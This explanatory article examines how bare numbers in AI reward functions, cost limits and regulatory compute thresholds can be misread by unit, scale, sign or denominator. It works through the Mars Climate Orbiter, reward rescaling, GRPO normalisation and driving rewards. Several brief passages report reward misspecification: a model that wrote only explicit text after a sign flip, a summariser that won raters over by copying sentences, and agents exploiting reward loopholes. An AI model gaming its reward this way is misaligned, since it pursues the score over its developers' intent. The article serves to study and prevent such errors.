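# Unit and scale ambiguity in numerical reward specifications and safety thresholds

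## What a bare number leaves out

People who build or regulate AI systems often express what they want as a number. Developers train a system to raise a score for its behaviour, and they cap the harm it may do along the way. Governments decide which systems need oversight by how much computation went into them. Unit and scale ambiguity arises when someone can interpret such a number in more than one way: as a total or a rate, a proportion or a percentage, a score where high is good or one where high is bad. Each complete interpretation is called a reading. Two readings of the same number can differ by a factor of a hundred or have opposite meanings.

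Three kinds of number recur: rewards, constraints and thresholds. In reinforcement learning, a training program gives a system a number, called a reward, for what it has just done, and adjusts the system to make the total large. A cleaning robot might gain 1 point for each square metre of floor it cleans and lose 100 for each collision. The rule that assigns the points is the reward function. A constraint takes one kind of harm out of the reward total and caps it separately. In the usual formulation, which *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states compactly, each step also has a second number, called a cost, and the system's way of acting is acceptable only if its expected total cost does not exceed a fixed limit. The robot's owner might allow an average of two collisions per cleaning run, however much floor it cleans. A threshold is a value that triggers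 a decision when it is crossed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the July 2026 wording of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk.

### The missing elements

ISO's *Quantities and units*, the opening chapter of the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines the value of a quantity as a number together with a reference, which may be a unit, a measuring procedure or a reference material. A rod's length can be written as 5.34 m or 534 cm, but 5.34 alone does not specify a length. A reader needs six pieces of information to interpret a number in an AI specification, and the table gives two invented readings for each.

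| Left out | Bare number | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A content filter scores 90% | It catches 90% of harmful messages | 90% of the messages it flags are harmful |
| Unit | A failure limit of 0.01 | The proportion 0.01, or 1 in 100 | 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Scale type | Risk level 4, against level 2 | Twice the risk | More risk, by an unknown amount |
| Direction | A score of 3 out of 10 | Poor, because 10 is safest | Good, because 10 is most dangerous |
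| Denominator | At most 2 collisions | Per cleaning run | Per year |
| Measuring procedure | 80% of test problems solved | One attempt at each problem | The best of ten attempts at each |

Knowing a number's unit is not enough to identify the quantity it measures. Heat capacity and entropy, for example, are both measured in joules per kelvin, so NIST's *SP 330*, an American guide to the metric system, warns that a unit symbol should never be a reader's only information about the quantity. Similarly, a cost limit in safe reinforcement learning bounds a total, but that total may count every step equally or give later steps less weight (discounting). *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses the discounted total in its theory, notes that many tasks set their limit on the undiscounted sum, and requires the limit to be on the same scale as the total it bounds.

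Units are easiest to lose when the quantity is a ratio or a count. By convention, writers omit the unit "one", so a refractive index of 1.32, a probability of 0.01 and a tally of 3 collisions all appear as bare numbers. Many numbers in AI specifications are of this kind. The percent sign is well defined and means 0.01, but NIST advises against the abbreviation ppb, for "parts per billion", because its meaning changes with the language (a German *Billion* is a million million). Digits can also be ambiguous. International rules allow either a point or a comma as the decimal marker, and many English writers break those rules by using the comma to separate thousands, so 1,250 can mean either twelve hundred and fifty or one and a quarter. Even a written unit can be unclear. *CQE* (2023), a paper on software that extracts quantities from text, lists 18 ambiguous symbols and names, including "pound"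 for money or mass, kt for kilotons or knots, and B for bytes or bels.

Getting the sign of a reward wrong can do more damage than getting its size wrong, because training then pushes the system towards the opposite of the goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a case from early work on training language models with human ratings, in which a code change flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to natural language, and with both signs reversed the model stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

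A bare percentage leaves out its denominator. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and about 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Either figure could appear in a headline, but readers can't calculate one from the other without knowing how many messages an affected person sends and how many of those show the signs. The company's figures on suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are even harder to compare because the criteria also differ. The figure for users covers only explicit indicators, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones.

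OpenAI adds that with events this rare, small differences in how it measures them can have a large effect on the numbers it reports. Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 shows the signs, and that a classifier catches every one of those but also flags 1 harmless message in 1,000. Out of 10,000 messages it flags about 11, so the raw count is about eleven times the true number. A stricter classifier would give a different number for the same week of conversations, so the measurement procedure belongs on the list too. The entry for *measurement* in the vocabulary from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) says that measuring always presupposes a description of the quantity, a procedure and the conditions under which someone carries it out. Sometimes the procedure replaces the unit. Engineers write a steel sample's hardness as 43.5 HRC (150 kg), which names a test and its load, because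 hardness of this kind has no unit.

### Scale types

A number's scale type determines which arithmetic operations on it are meaningful. The standard classification comes from the Harvard psychologist Stevens, who wanted to settle a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated the question for seven years. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) answered that measurement means assigning numerals to things by a rule, and that different rules produce different scales. Stevens identifies a scale's type by asking how much its numbers could be changed and still serve their purpose.

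On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, and any two could be swapped. An ordinal scale fixes only the order. On Stevens's example, the scale of mineral hardness, one can rank minerals or find the median of a set, but the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. ISO also treats a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five as ordinal, so a fall from 4 to 2 means that the pain has eased, but not that it has halved.

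Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is on an interval scale, where equal differences mean equal amounts but the zero is a convention. The ratio of two temperatures therefore depends on where the scale puts its zero. If it was 10 °C yesterday and is 20 °C today, the ratio is 2 in Celsius, 1.36 in Fahrenheit (50 and 68 degrees), and 1.04 in kelvins, which are measured from absolute zero (about 283 and 293). Comparisons between differences are the same on each scale. If tomorrow reaches 30 °C (86 °F), the two daily rises are equal, at 10 degrees each in Celsius and 18 each in Fahrenheit.

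The algebra is short. Converting between such scales means replacing each value $x$ by $ax + b$, with $a$ positive, which is a positive affine transformation. In a ratio of two differences the $b$ cancels by subtraction and the $a$ by division:

$$\frac{(ax_1+b)-(ax_2+b)}{(ax_3+b)-(ax_4+b)}=\frac{x_1-x_2}{x_3-x_4}$$

The ratio of two converted values, $(ax_1+b)/(ax_2+b)$, changes with the unit because $b$ doesn't cancel. "Twice as much" holds in every unit only when $b$ has to be zero, as in converting feet to metres. Scales with this property are called ratio scales, and they include length, weight, durations and counts.

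Statisticians have argued about this scheme ever since. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use it to guide the design of statistical software ignore the original criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens was less strict than some of his followers, and conceded that averaging ordinal scores, though improper, often gives fruitful results. A number's type also depends partly on how it is used. Shirt numbers are labels, but if a club hands them out in order of joining, they also rank its players by seniority.

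None of this undermines a more modest principle, which *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains with inches and centimetres. Both are legitimate ways to write a length, so one should rely only on statistics that do not change with the choice between them. In AI, the principle helps identify what kind of scale a claim needs. "Stop if the risk level reaches 4" requires only that the levels be ordered, while "The update halved the harm score" requires a ratio scale, with a true zero. Rewards usually need a scale between these two, since rescaling every reward often leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as does adding the same constant to all of them under some conditions.

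### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of a well-documented unit error. The probe, which cost $125 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, left Earth in December 1998 to serve as a weather satellite at Mars. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built it and ran its daily operations, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California calculated its path. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces what went wrong between the two teams.

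The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array kept adding momentum to the wheels, so small thrusters fired from time to time to remove it, and each firing also nudged the spacecraft slightly off its path. A program on the ground, SM_FORCES, recorded the thrusters' impulse (force multiplied by time) in the Angular Momentum Desaturation file. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote the values in pound-force seconds. JPL's navigation software read them as newton-seconds, as specified. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the software underestimated every nudge by that factor. The software on board the spacecraft did the calculation in metric units and was correct.

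Each error was small, but the firings came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, so the errors added up. The orbiter was supposed to make its first closest pass 226 km above Mars. The navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km in the last week, and to as low as 110 km about an hour before arrival. The orbiter disappeared behind the planet on 23 September 1999 and never regained contact. It could survive a pass as low as 80 km, but with the units corrected, the pass works out at 57 km.

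Nobody caught the error in nine months of flight, for several reasons. For the first four months the file was unusable because of other problems, mostly formatting errors, and the navigators made their own estimates from the contractor's emails. They began using the file in April 1999 and saw within a week that its figures were too low. But they could directly measure the spacecraft's motion only along the line of sight from Earth, using the Doppler shift of its signal, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The navigation team had joined shortly before launch, had taken no part in testing the ground software, and assumed that the orbiter resembled an earlier one. Until long after launch they did not know that the spacecraft was sending back its own calculations of each velocity change. NASA's board thought that comparing those calculations with the tracking data early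 on might have exposed the error. Evaluators of AI systems use the same kind of check, comparing results with something already known. The navigators raised their concerns by email but not through the formal system for tracking anomalies. The board also found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

The navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies on 27 September, four days after the loss, and the mismatch came to light two days later. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, JPL's director, Edward Stone, called it a "simple error" and emphasized the failure to recognize and correct it. That emphasis seems right, because the project had written the unit down in the proper document, but nobody compared the file with that document. An error by a factor of 4.45 in a small correction also does not look absurd, as an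 error by a factor of a million would have.

### Vague words and wrong measures

Nobody on the orbiter project disputed that impulse was the quantity to record, which distinguishes the case from two other faults that people often call ambiguity.

Before giving any number, Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with appropriate technical tools. That phrase is vague, and no conversion factor will clarify it. Somebody has to choose among many reasonable interpretations. The article's figure of 10²⁵ operations raises narrower questions, such as which operations to count, and each answer gives a definite result for a given model.

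A clearly specified number can also measure the wrong thing. In the 2019 project with the flipped sign, the researchers also trained a model to summarize texts. For each comparison, they took 1,024 texts, asked three people to choose between two summaries of each text, one of them the model's, and counted the texts on which a majority chose the model's. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that the model beat human-written summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The quantity, denominator, direction and procedure are all stated. But the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source, and the researchers concluded that their raters had not been judging the quality they had in mind, perhaps because copying is quick to check. Restating the 96% in other units would not fix this problem. The sign error was the opposite fault, since the ratings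 were right but the program applied them backwards.

A rough test for ambiguity is whether two people who agree on everything the system did, and on what is worth counting, could still disagree about whether it has passed the limit. When a specification has other faults as well, readers have to settle what the number means first. For example, nobody can judge whether a failure limit of 0.01 is too strict without knowing whether it allows one failure in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

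## What the size of a single reward means

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually treat the unit of reward as a convention. Amin and Singh (2016) write in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent should not care "whether its reward is represented in dollars or cents". This holds for an agent that always acts optimally in a task that never ends. But many agents can end a task early, choose partly at random, or train under a penalty with a fixed weight, and their behavior changes with the size of the reward or the position of its zero.

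### Why the unit often doesn't matter

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The best and worst outcomes can have any two values, say 1 and 0. An outcome in between has the same utility as the gamble on best and worst that the person finds equally good. If she is indifferent between a week in Wales for certain and an 80% chance of the best outcome (with a 20% chance of the worst), the week in Wales has a utility of 0.8.

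The only free choices were the two starting values. Someone who starts from 50 and 10 instead of 1 and 0 gets 42 for Wales, and both sets of numbers rank every gamble the same way. So utilities are defined only up to a positive affine transformation, which puts them on an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius.

The same algebra works for rewards. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and its value is the average total reward it earns, usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ (below 1) at each step:

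$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Replacing every reward $r$ with $ar+b$, where $a$ is positive, turns $J(\pi)$ into $aJ(\pi)+b/(1-\gamma)$. The added term is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Amin and Singh prove this and its converse, that two reward functions on the same states differ only by such a transformation if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh propose rescaling every reward function this way, so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The convention is handy, but it makes each number depend on the whole list. Adding a fifth state worth 101 would change the first four rewards to 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03.

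In a single environment, one can change the rewards much more than this without changing the ranking of policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists exactly which changes preserve the ranking. One can multiply all rewards by a positive constant, or move reward between the possible results of a chance event while keeping the average the same. One can also use potential shaping, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Discounting aside, this is like giving a cleaning robot 10 points whenever it enters the kitchen and taking them back when it leaves. The robot can't gain by going in and out, but the reward for stepping through the door has gone from 0 to 10. The reward for a single step is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of how good the step was.

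### When the agent can stop

Adding a constant to every reward is safe only if the agent can't affect how many rewards it collects. Suppose a maze has an exit five steps away and a time limit of 100 steps, and the agent gets −1 for each step. Walking straight out earns −5 and wandering until time runs out earns −100, so the best policy is to leave. Adding 2 to the reward for each step makes it +1. Walking straight out then earns 5 and wandering earns 100, so the best policy is to stay away from the exit.

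The proof that adding a constant doesn't matter assumes an agent that moves between states forever and collects the constant in every state. For the proof to apply to the maze, "finished" must count as a state that also pays the extra 2 at each remaining step. Then leaving earns 5 + 95 × 2 = 195 and wandering earns 100, so the gap is still 95.

In a task that can end, zero is the reward the agent gets per step after finishing, so reward is on a ratio scale. Multiplying every reward by 100 is still harmless, but adding a constant to make them all positive may produce an agent that stalls.

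### Choice at a fixed temperature

Scaling stops being harmless when choices are partly random. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a standard model of a person who compares two sequences of events with total rewards $G$ and $G'$. The probability that she prefers the first is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G-G')}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better one. With $\beta=1$ and totals of 1 and 0, she picks the better one 73% of the time. Multiply both totals by 100 and the chance that she picks the worse one falls to about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Adding a constant to both totals still does nothing, because it cancels in the subtraction. But anyone who converts the reward from dollars to cents must also divide $\beta$ by 100, or the same formula will describe a different person.

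The name of this parameter can also mislead readers. Lang and colleagues call $\beta$ an inverse temperature, by analogy with physics, where heat makes particles move more randomly. Skalse and Abate put $\beta$ in the same place in their formula but call it a temperature. If a specification gives a "temperature of 10" and the rewards differ by 1, a reader who divides the difference by 10 gets a 52.5% preference for the higher-reward option, while one who multiplies by 10 gets 99.995%.

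### Training with a penalty for drift

Developers who train language models on human ratings often add a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from the one they started with. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the quantity that training raises for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here $r$ is the score for the reply, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ is the original, or reference, model. This $\beta$ plays a different role from the $\beta$ in the choice formula. On average, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

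The best possible model under this objective has a simple form, which *FlipGuard* (2024) credits to a line of work going back to Peters and Schaal in 2007:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the average of $R$ is $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Training can't affect the first term, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

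The reward appears in the solution only as $r/\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10%, and B's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta=1$, the best model gives B 23% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives B 99.96% of the time. If someone divides all the rewards by 10 and leaves $\beta$ at 0.1, the best model gives B 23% of the time again. So "a reward of 1" and "a penalty weight of 0.1" are both incomplete on their own. The weight is measured in reward points per nat of drift, so the same weight has a different effect when the size of a point changes.

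The 2019 project dealt with this by rescaling its reward so that replies from the reference model had an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. This kept the weight of $\beta$ stable relative to the reward when the researchers retrained it. But training runs that differed only in their random seeds sometimes drifted by very different amounts at the same $\beta$, so for some experiments the researchers set a target for drift and let the program adjust $\beta$ by at most 2% at a time. One target was 8 nats, which also needs a denominator because it covers a whole continuation of 24 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), or a third of a nat per token.

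### Working back from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. If the unit of reward has no effect on behaviour, behaviour can't reveal the unit. Amin and Singh imagine a researcher who can watch a perfectly rational agent in as many environments as she likes. She can rule out many candidate reward functions, but never a rescaled or shifted version of the true one. She also can't rule out a reward of zero for everything, because any behaviour would be rational under it.

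An imperfect agent's choices reveal more about the size of a reward than an optimal agent's do. How often a person picks the worse of two options is evidence of how much worse it is, but interpreting that evidence requires knowing the inverse temperature $\beta$, which measures how strongly rewards influence her choices. If she picks the better option 73% of the time, the gap between the two is 1 when $\beta=1$ and 0.1 when $\beta=10$. Skalse and Abate prove that a researcher who assumes the wrong $\beta$ will still rank all policies correctly, given enough data. They find that this does not hold for a wrong discount factor, which can change which policies look best.

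A correct ranking is enough for choosing a policy, but not for a claim that depends on the size of a gap, such as "this policy is within 0.05 of optimal". Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, accept a candidate reward function if, under that function, the expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a threshold $\Delta$. In their example, an expert who narrowly prefers muffins to cake and hates the vegetable soup eats the muffin. One candidate scores the muffin at 0.99, the cake at 1 and the soup at −1, so the expert's loss is 0.01. Another scores the soup at 1 and both of the others at −1, so the loss is 2. A threshold of 0.05 correctly accepts the first and rejects the second.

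In hundredths, the losses are 1 and 200, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects both. Lazzati and colleagues avoid this by requiring every reward to lie between −1 and 1. This fixes the unit for one step, but the loss is a total over the whole task. In a one-step task, totals can span a range of 2, so 0.05 is 2.5% of the range. With 100 steps, the range is 200, and 0.05 is 0.025% of it. Rescaling the rewards would not change a percentage of the optimum, but adding a constant would. For example, 0.99 is 99% of 1, but adding 1 to both makes it 99.5%.

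Confusing the units can also increase the number of trial episodes the method needs, because that number grows with the inverse square of the error tolerated in estimating these losses. Someone who switched the rewards from dollars to cents but forgot to change the tolerance would need 10,000 times as many episodes.

### What a reward model's scores measure

When no formula can capture what people want, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgments. In early work for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so the researchers asked them to pick the best of several replies instead. The reward model is then trained to give scores that make those picks likely. With two replies, the usual formula is the choice rule above with $\beta$ set to 1, known as the Bradley–Terry model after the statisticians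 who published it in 1952. Under this model, the first reply's score minus the second's is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first.

This gives a difference in reward a definite meaning, and we can convert that difference into other units. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve but scale it so that a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one. A reward difference of one is therefore 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

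| Difference in reward | Odds of preferring the better reply | Win rate | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62.2% | 87 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% | 174 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% | 347 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 869 |

A single reward score can't be interpreted on its own, because the scale has no fixed zero. Lang and colleagues restate a theorem that even unlimited comparisons determine total rewards only up to an added constant. The ambiguity is greater for language models, because raters compare replies to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the scores of all replies to one prompt would change none of the predicted choices, so each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. If a reward model gives 3 to a poem and 2 to a piece of code written for a different prompt, the comparisons in its training data do not support the conclusion that the poem is the better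 reply.

Rescaling changes the unit again. After developers rescale the scores to a variance of 1, a difference of 1 means one standard deviation in the scores of the reference model's replies. If the raw scores had a standard deviation of 2, a rescaled difference of 1 corresponds to a win rate of 88%, compared with 73% for a raw difference of 1. Readers need to know whether published scores were rescaled before they can convert them into win rates.

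The log-odds also measure how much raters agree, which is different from how much better a reply is. Nearly everyone will prefer a reply that differs from another only by a corrected typo, so the difference in score should be large even though the improvement is tiny. Careless raters shrink all the differences. In the 2019 project, the researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way choices, and with their hired raters on only 38% for one task and 46% for another. A reward model trained on the noisier labels would tend to give smaller differences in score, even if everyone had the same tastes.

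### Clipping

All of these results concern the best policy, not how training reaches it. Multiplying the rewards by 100 also multiplies the basic training update by 100, which can make learning unstable. DeepMind researchers faced this problem in 2013, when they built a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen image. Some games award points in ones and others in hundreds, and the researchers wanted the same settings to work for all of them. So they changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros unchanged.

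Clipping of this sort can change which policy is best, because it is not an affine transformation. In Ms. Pac-Man a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost 200, so a good player will give up several pellets to catch a ghost. After clipping, each is worth 1, so the same choice lowers the total reward. In 2016 DeepMind researchers published an alternative, Pop-Art, which rescales the network's learning targets using their running average and spread, so a ghost is still worth more than a pellet.

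### Dividing by the group's spread

A popular way of training models to reason removes scale separately for each question. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and used it to raise their model's score on a benchmark of competition mathematics from 46.8% to 51.7%. The model writes a group of answers to the same question and a program gives each a reward $r_i$. Training then encourages or discourages each answer in proportion to its advantage:

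$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

For four answers with rewards (0, 0, 0, 1), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the good answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. For rewards (0, 0, 0, 100), the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 43.3, but the advantages are the same, so the model gets an identical update. Rewards of (0, 0, 0, 0.01) would also give the same result. In effect, the unit of reward is the standard deviation within each group.

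Small details of the code can bring the scale back. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which applies GRPO to recommending items to people, proves that rescaling has no effect provided that the denominator is the standard deviation and nothing else. Programs often add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.0001 and the rewards are (0, 0, 0, 0.0002), it halves every advantage. (The paper's standard deviation divides by one less than the group size. On that convention the advantages in the example above are 1.5 and −0.5, so even "the standard deviation" has two readings.)

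Noise is a more serious worry. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that when rewards are estimated from a limited sample of people, differences no larger than the sampling error still produce full-sized advantages, whose direction depends on who happened to respond. The paper also points out that with only two answers per question, the division keeps only the sign of the difference, so rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 count the same as 0 and 1, much as in clipping. In larger groups the effect is less predictable. For a reward that included a diversity bonus, the division shifted the answer probabilities at which training settles by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the calculated values.

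Most reasoning models train on rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The size of a reward is therefore clear, but how much each question should count is disputed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that when the model gets a question nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the rewards for that question have a small spread, so dividing by the spread gives the question extra weight. The paper calls this a difficulty bias and proposes a version of GRPO without the division, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right").

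Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the size of the effect. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With GRPO's division by $\sigma$, the update is $\sigma$ times a contrast between right and wrong answers. Without the division, it is $\sigma^2$ times the same contrast. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.33 if one answer is right and 0.5 if four are right. For an equal contrast, the harder question therefore gets an update 66% as large as the evenly split one under GRPO, and 44% as large without the division. The division narrows the disadvantage of hard questions but doesn't make them dominate. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that very hard and very easy problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division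 and 13.9% without it.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wants to maximize. Training without the division raises the average success rate $p$, while training with it in large groups raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which gives more weight to a rise from 1% to 2% than to a rise from 50% to 51%. Only the first scale matches the accuracy figures that developers usually report, but neither is the natural scale for progress.

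Experiments have not settled whether removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards improves training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, models trained with Dr. GRPO, which removes it, wrote much shorter wrong answers, but Dr. GRPO also drops a division by answer length, which is a likelier cause. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) removed only the division by the standard deviation and found that scores for honest expression of uncertainty rose by 0.06 on average. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model solved 52.6% of school mathematics problems with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO, a gain no bigger than the variation between runs.

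*Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares training techniques on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, offers the best explanation for the mixed results. On easy problems the rewards soon became nearly identical, so their standard deviation shrank, and dividing by it inflated the updates and made training unstable. On hard problems the standard deviation stayed large and the division made little difference. Dividing by the standard deviation does not seem to hold hard questions back. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that the multiplier $1/\sigma$ was about 17% larger for its hardest questions than for easy ones. The hardest questions lagged because all eight answers usually got the same reward, which left nothing to learn from. They contributed to an average of 2.1 training steps per run, compared with 5.3 for easy questions.

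Liu and colleagues had the most success with a compromise that subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, 1,024 answers in their set-up. This also seems to preserve the meaning of graded rewards better. Converting every reward from dollars to cents still leaves the updates unchanged, but a question with rewards of (0, 0, 0, 100) now gets an update 100 times as large as one in the same batch with rewards of (0, 0, 0, 1).

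### Reversed signs

None of these ways of removing scale protects against a reward with the wrong sign. Multiplying a reward by −1 is not a positive affine transformation, but it preserves a mean of 0, a variance of 1, and the sizes of GRPO's advantages. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a model that wrote only sexually explicit text after a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. Checking the reward's scale could not have revealed this error.

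The text was fluent because, with the score reversed and the penalty intact, the best model is proportional to $\rho(y|x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the original language model reweighted towards whatever the raters liked least. The published account of the bug is itself slightly ambiguous. Taken literally, flipping both signs in $r-\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ gives $-r+\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, which would reward the model for drifting away from natural language and produce gibberish. Presumably the first flip reversed the whole expression and the second restored the penalty's original sign.

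Another sign is reversed in the paper itself, where the formula for the reward model's loss gives the average log-probability of the raters' choices without a minus sign. Training lowers the loss, so a program that followed the formula exactly would learn to predict the choices the raters did not make. The reward models in the experiments clearly learned the raters' preferences, so the code must have used the correct sign.

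With the bug that did reach the code, the people rating the samples could see something was wrong but had no way to halt the training. The researchers suggested a safeguard from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

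## Adding rewards and penalties measured in different units

Converting every reward from dollars to cents leaves the best policy unchanged. Converting only some of them can change it completely, and that mistake is easy to make when a reward function combines several quantities. Designers usually multiply each quantity by a weight and add the results:

$$R = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Suppose a reward is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is a distance in kilometres and $x_2$ is a number of crashes. Then $w_1$ is in points per kilometre and $w_2$ is in points per crash. The size of a point is arbitrary, but it cancels in the ratio $|w_2/w_1|$, which is the number of kilometres that offsets one crash. This exchange rate, which is not written explicitly in the formula, determines which risks are worth taking.

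Suppose a self-driving car receives +1 point per kilometre and −100 per crash. An agent that maximizes its total will accept an extra crash whenever it gains more than 100 km of progress. If a programmer then switches the distance unit to metres without changing either weight, the agent will accept an extra crash for anything over 100 metres. The programmer should have reduced the distance weight to 0.001 points per metre, but +1 and −100 look as reasonable as they did before.

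### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Published reward functions contain exchange rates that are almost as strange. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. These included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues that specialize in autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked 10 to reconstruct in full. Only one of the 10 thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip, so the team wrote to the other nine papers' authors.

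One of the 10 systems, CIRL, receives a reward equal to its speed in km/h at every time step and loses 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. A step lasts a tenth of a second, so at 60 km/h the car covers 1.67 metres per step and earns 60 points, or 36 points per metre. The rate per metre is the same at other speeds. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian therefore equals the reward for driving 2.8 metres. If speed were measured in metres per second, the penalty would equal the reward for driving 10 metres. If each step also lasted one second, it would equal the reward for driving 100 metres.

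The appendix of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes a reward function for CARLA, a driving simulator, that gives 1 point per metre and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. At that rate, wrecking the car cancels the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The weight would make more sense if damage were measured in a unit that produces large values. For example, stopping a 1,500 kg car from 60 km/h takes an impulse of 25,000 newton-seconds, which at the same weight would cancel the reward for half a metre. An error in a number like this is also hard to spot. In a later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the weight as two millionths, a tenth of the figure in the paper.

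Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four means that a reward function is faulty:

- It pays for hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same.
- It ranks two trips in the opposite order from people.
- It implies a greater tolerance for risk than people have.
- Agents trained on it learn to exploit a loophole.

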